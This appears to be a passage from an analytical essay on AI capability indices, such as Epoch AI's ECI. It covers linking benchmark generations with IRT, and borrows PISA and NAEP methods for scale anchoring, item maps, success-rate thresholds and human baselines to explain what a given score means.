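The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, has changed much more. The blogger datamager reports that its top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the best models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, and the company had replaced easy benchmarks with harder ones. For example, a model that scores 90%, 70% and 47% on three equally weighted benchmarks averages 69%. Replacing the first benchmark with one on which the model scores 66% lowers the average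 to 61%. By datamager's count, one version change halved the worst-affected model's score.

datamager refitted the company's benchmark scores with a version of IRT that keeps old models' scores fixed. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900, so the trend points upwards again. Adding benchmarks changes the old scores by exactly zero, but only because the method doesn't allow them to change, so any old errors stay in. The pace is also uncertain. datamager gives two rates of recent progress, 302 and 519 points a year, which lead to forecasts of about 2346 and 2667 for the end of 2027.

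PISA faced a similar change in 2015, when most countries moved from paper to computers. In a trial beforehand, the switching countries gave the old questions in both forms. The questions' difficulties on paper and on computer had a correlation of 0.94, and most questions worked the same way in both. For those that didn't, PISA estimated separate difficulties for paper and computer while keeping the other questions as the link. AI evaluators could do the same when they change a harness, by running a panel of models with both harnesses and treating any benchmark whose difficulty shifts as two separate tests.

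PISA also checks whether questions are unusually hard or easy in particular countries. According to the OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014), PISA asks countries to look for translation and printing errors whenever a question's difficulty differs from its international value by more than 0.65 units. In one example, three mathematics questions differed by 0.83 to 1.43 units. Publishing such differences between generations of AI models would help readers judge which benchmarks are safe to use as anchors.

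### What a published trend should state

Costa's checklist for forecasts asks for the exact benchmark versions, the method of linking them, the models and software, and how far the sources depend on one another. He also wants forecasters to test their methods on past data, including periods when the measurements changed. For a capability trend, readers need at least the following:

- **Links.** Which benchmarks and models connect the generations, how many models each pair of neighbouring benchmarks shares, and how many of those scores are away from the floor and ceiling.
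- **Versions.** The edition of the index, the versions of the tests and harnesses, and the old models' scores before and after each revision.
- **An interval with linking error.** The interval should say which errors it includes. If it leaves out the choice of benchmarks, it will probably be too narrow.
- **Results with each anchor left out.** Where several anchors are closely related, the analyst should also leave out the whole group, because removing one at a time can hide a shift they share.

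An invented example might read: "On the September edition, the best models gained 0.55 units a year between 2024 and 2026 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.74, including linking error). Eight benchmarks link the two years. Leaving out any one gives 0.49 to 0.60, and leaving out all three coding benchmarks gives 0.41." A reader could tell that the models almost certainly improved, that the pace is uncertain by about a third either way, and that coding accounts for a good part of the improvement.

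## What can a model with a given score do?

An ECI of 140 means very little by itself because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing score differences to the distance between two familiar models. On their scale, o1-mini is 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump". They admit that we still can't tell from this which tasks a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do. People who run school surveys have the same problem with their scores, and they address it by describing tasks.

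### From a score to a description

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, has used a method called scale anchoring since 1984. Loomis (2018), in *Anchor Studies for Analysis of NAEP Achievement Levels*, describes how it typically worked in the early studies:

1. Choose a few scores along the scale, such as 200, 250, 300 and 350.
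2. For each one, find the questions that pupils at about that score (within 12.5 points) answer correctly 65% of the time.
3. Keep a question only if the success rate is at least 30 percentage points lower at the next chosen score down.
4. Ask subject experts to read the remaining questions and summarise what a pupil needs to know to answer them.

The third step matters because a description of 300 should say what pupils at 300 can do that pupils at 250 mostly can't.

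A simpler tool, the item map, places each question on the scale at the score where a stated share of pupils answer it correctly. A teacher can then look up a score of 300 and read the questions just below and above it.

PISA divides its scale into levels and describes each one. *Proficiency Levels*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics, explains what it means to be at a level. A pupil at the bottom of a level has a 62% chance of answering its easiest questions correctly and a 42% chance on its hardest, and gets about 52% right overall, so a pupil can be at Level 4 and get nearly half of the Level 4 questions wrong. At the top of a level, the figures are 78%, 62% and 70%.

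### How often is often enough?

The surveys use different success rates to decide whether a pupil can do something. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)*, PISA's statistical model defines a question's difficulty at a 50% success rate, but PISA often uses 62% when it describes levels. NAEP's *Item Mapping Procedures* gives 65% for written answers and 74% for multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure is higher to allow for guessing, since a pupil who knows the answer 65% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options is right 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 74%, of the time.

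NAEP rejected a threshold of 50% because an even chance didn't seem like mastery, and 80% because a pupil who succeeds 70% of the time would count as unable to do the question. The compromise between them has some mathematical support. Without guessing, the information a question provides is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a right answer, and peaks at 50%. The psychometrician Huynh Huynh considered only the information from right answers, which is proportional to P²(1 − P) and peaks at two-thirds. But there is no strong reason to ignore wrong answers, and NAEP acknowledges that it relied partly on intuition.

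Practical needs also affected the choice. Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, recounts that NAEP began with 80% in reading. When its staff tried 80% in mathematics, too few questions qualified at the top of the scale, so they chose 65%, midway between 80% and 50%. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy, later had trouble finding examples for its Advanced level at 65%, so it went down to 50%. Experts then told the Board that 50% was not ideal and didn't match the item maps (National Assessment Governing Board, 2018).

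Requiring a high success rate before counting people as able to do a task can mislead the public. A 1992 survey of American adults required 80%. On one of its reading tasks, about an appliance repair, 72% of adults answered correctly, but only 52% had a high enough score to count as able to do it. The *New York Times* showed tasks like this one and reported that about half of adults couldn't answer anything harder. Kolstad calculates that raising the required rate from 50% to 65% on another of the survey's scales has the same effect as subtracting about 20 points from every adult's score, when each reporting level was only 50 points wide. He suggests that nobody would accept the subtraction if the survey did it openly.

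### The same map for benchmarks

We can make an item map for AI by turning the ECI's equation around. A model reaches a success rate p on benchmark b when its capability is

C = D_b + logit(p) / α_b,

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the answer is just the benchmark's difficulty. At any other rate, the slope matters too.

Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 1.0 and slope 1, and benchmark B has difficulty 1.3 and slope 4. The capability a model needs is:

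| Success rate | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.94 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 65% | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| 80% | 2.39 | 1.65 |

Benchmark A is easier than B at a 50% success rate, but B is much easier at 80%. The order changes at about 60%, which a model with a capability of 1.4 reaches on both benchmarks. A map that used PISA's 62% or NAEP's 65% would therefore show B as easier, while a map that used 50% would show A as easier.

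The same thing happens with real benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI, so they share a point on the 50% map. But WeirdML's slope is much gentler, so on a map at 80%, ARC-AGI-1 is at 152.0 and WeirdML is at 162.7. At 14 points a year, that gap is about nine months of progress.

The right success rate to use depends on the purpose, as Kolstad also argues for school tests. A company that wants to hand work to a model should look at 80% or higher. Someone worried about cyberattacks should look at a much lower rate, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success in twenty. METR publishes its time horizons at both 50% and 80%, and a capability index could easily do the same with its map.

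On a scale fitted to single tasks with the one-parameter model, like CAISI's, tasks stay in the same order whatever success rate is required. The model gives every task the same slope, so raising the required rate from 50% to 80% moves every task up by the same amount, about 240 points on CAISI's scale. But if the real slopes differ, the map won't show the difference.

### Epoch AI's expected scores

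Epoch AI has published a chart that converts an ECI value into expected scores on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. It was based on an earlier edition of the index, with 39 benchmarks. The data behind it give a rough idea of what different scores mean:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
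| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 54% | no score | no score |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | no score |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | no score | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | no score | 87% | 25% |

We can also apply NAEP's anchoring rules to these data. Five model versions with mock AIME results are within half a point of 140 on the scale, and they average 70% on the test. Seven are within half a point of 130, and they average 15%. The success rate at 140 is above 65% and more than 30 percentage points higher than at 130, so the test qualifies at 140. We could describe 140 as the level where models solve most of a mock AIME paper. FrontierMath doesn't qualify at any level up to 150.

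That description is less reliable than it looks, because models with nearly the same ECI can perform very differently on a single benchmark. Three models in the data have ECIs within 0.02 points of each other, at about 138.6, but on the mock AIME Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%, o3-mini 64% and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%. With a budget for extended thinking, Opus 4.1 scored 69%, but its ECI rose by only two points. All five model versions near 140 were also reasoning models, and none of the seven near 130 were. The contrast between the two levels may therefore partly reflect the difference between reasoning models and other models, and the description would be less accurate for a model that reached 140 in some other way.

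The differences can be even larger among weak models. At an ECI of about 104, Falcon-40B scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 66%.

The chart's shaded bands are much narrower than the spread of individual models, so readers could easily miss that spread. To make the bands, Epoch AI resampled its scores, refitted the index to each sample and recorded how much the curves moved. A band therefore shows how well we know the expected score at a given ECI, not where a particular model will score, and Epoch AI warns that models can fall outside it. A range for individual models would be more useful to somebody choosing a model, and Epoch AI could calculate it from the differences between actual and predicted scores, which it already has.

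### Placing people on the scale

Another way to give the numbers meaning is to put people on the same scale. When Epoch AI introduced the index, a member of its team pointed out that it had no human baseline. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from March 2026, tried to supply one. The lab collected human scores from benchmark papers, sorted them into groups by expertise, and entered each group in the Rosetta Stone data as if it were another AI model. The fit then gave each group a capability:

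| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

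By this measure, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The lab forecast that they would reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The idea is sensible, but the human data are far too weak to support those dates. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing. The 40% on MATH comes from one computer science student. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate from the paper that introduced the test. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance measures how often human experts agreed with each other, not how well they did on the test.

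The top group depends on one leading player of a geography game and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist scored 90% on the whole of MATH, but the lab entered this as a score on the hardest level. If that benchmark has a slope of 2, a score of 95% instead of 90% would place the medallist 0.37 units higher, judged on this test alone. That is about eight months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, while the whole forecast interval is only ten months wide.

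People and models find different things hard. The lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple puzzles, because people do well on them and models have struggled. When it put them back, average humans ranked above both generalists and domain experts. The fit estimates difficulty from AI results, so average humans got credit for doing well on tests that are hard for models, while the experts had mostly taken science tests. Adding made-up but plausible scores for the missing combinations of group and benchmark moved most of the expert groups back above the average humans.

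An AI model at "Domain Expert" level may be unable to work out which of two boxes will fall over, though we usually assume that a chemist who can solve a doctoral problem can do this too. The label therefore suggests much more than the data support. One reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had already warned that expert-level benchmark scores don't mean a model can replace an expert, because benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work.

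The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, compares people and models on four separate skills, which makes the results more believable but harder to summarize. By late August 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, though the lab attributes this largely to breadth of recall. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and specialists scored 43%. On long computer tasks, the best models performed about as well as generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average humans but not experts.

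Even these results depend on which run of the software we look at. The lab ran the fit ten times, and four runs matched the scores equally well but put the human groups in somewhat different places. In those four runs, the best models are still below average humans on puzzles and will soon be above every human group on computer tasks.

### Rating what a task demands

All these maps estimate difficulty from test results. We could instead read each task and judge what it requires. The OECD has done this broadly with nine AI Capability Indicators, each of which describes five levels, the highest being full human equivalence. Its experts placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3. Such descriptions are easy to read but much too coarse for comparing two recent models.

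*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) offers a more detailed version, with rubrics for 18 scales that cover demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, assigning each question a level on every scale, from 0 for no demand up to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

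The ratings can also predict whether a model will succeed on a question it hasn't tried. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o, but were less reliable on benchmarks unlike those used to train the predictor. This accuracy depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time.

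The big advantage is that a new task gets a place on the scales before any model has attempted it, and that place doesn't move when better models come out. The weakness is that the placement depends on judgment. Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995), in *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions*, asked mathematics educators to match questions to NAEP's written levels. The educators disagreed, and the descriptions didn't match what pupils could do. A single AI rater will look more consistent than a panel of educators, but it could be consistently wrong about what makes a task hard for other models.

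### Where descriptions run out

An item map for pupils uses single questions, but most AI maps use whole benchmarks. If a model always completes the same 80% of the repairs in a software benchmark and never the rest, "can repair software 80% of the time" is wrong about every task. Describing which repairs the model can and cannot make would be much more useful, but this requires results for individual tasks.

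A description can also go out of date when the questions change. NAEP checked for this in 2003 by having the same panels describe its mathematics questions from 1992 and from 2003. Loomis reports strong similarities in grade 4 and considerable similarity in grade 8. But the geometry problems that grade 8 pupils could solve at two of the levels were "quite different" in the two years, even though the test had kept one framework and changed only in small ways. Epoch AI's index has no such framework and has gone from the 39 benchmarks behind the chart to 59, so a description of a score of 140 from the old edition needs checking before anyone applies it to a new model.

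The ends of the scale are the hardest to describe. In 2022, some of PISA's mathematics subscales had no questions at the lowest levels, so the OECD did not describe those levels or report the share of pupils at them. The top level in science, Level 6, covers all scores from 708 points up, so pupils who score 710 and 850 get the same description. In 2018, 0.8% of pupils in OECD countries reached that level.

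In AI, people care most about the top end of the scale. If a new model passes nearly every task on the map, the map can show what the model does well but not what it fails at.

The testing company ACT studied NAEP's reading levels and sorted the questions for each level into three lists. A question was "can do" if pupils at the bottom of the level had at least a 50% chance of answering it correctly, "challenging" if pupils reached 50% somewhere within the level, and "can't do" if pupils at the top were still below 50%. An AI index could publish the same three lists for each range of scores. If the "can't do" list for the highest range is empty, the index needs harder tasks before it can describe the best models.
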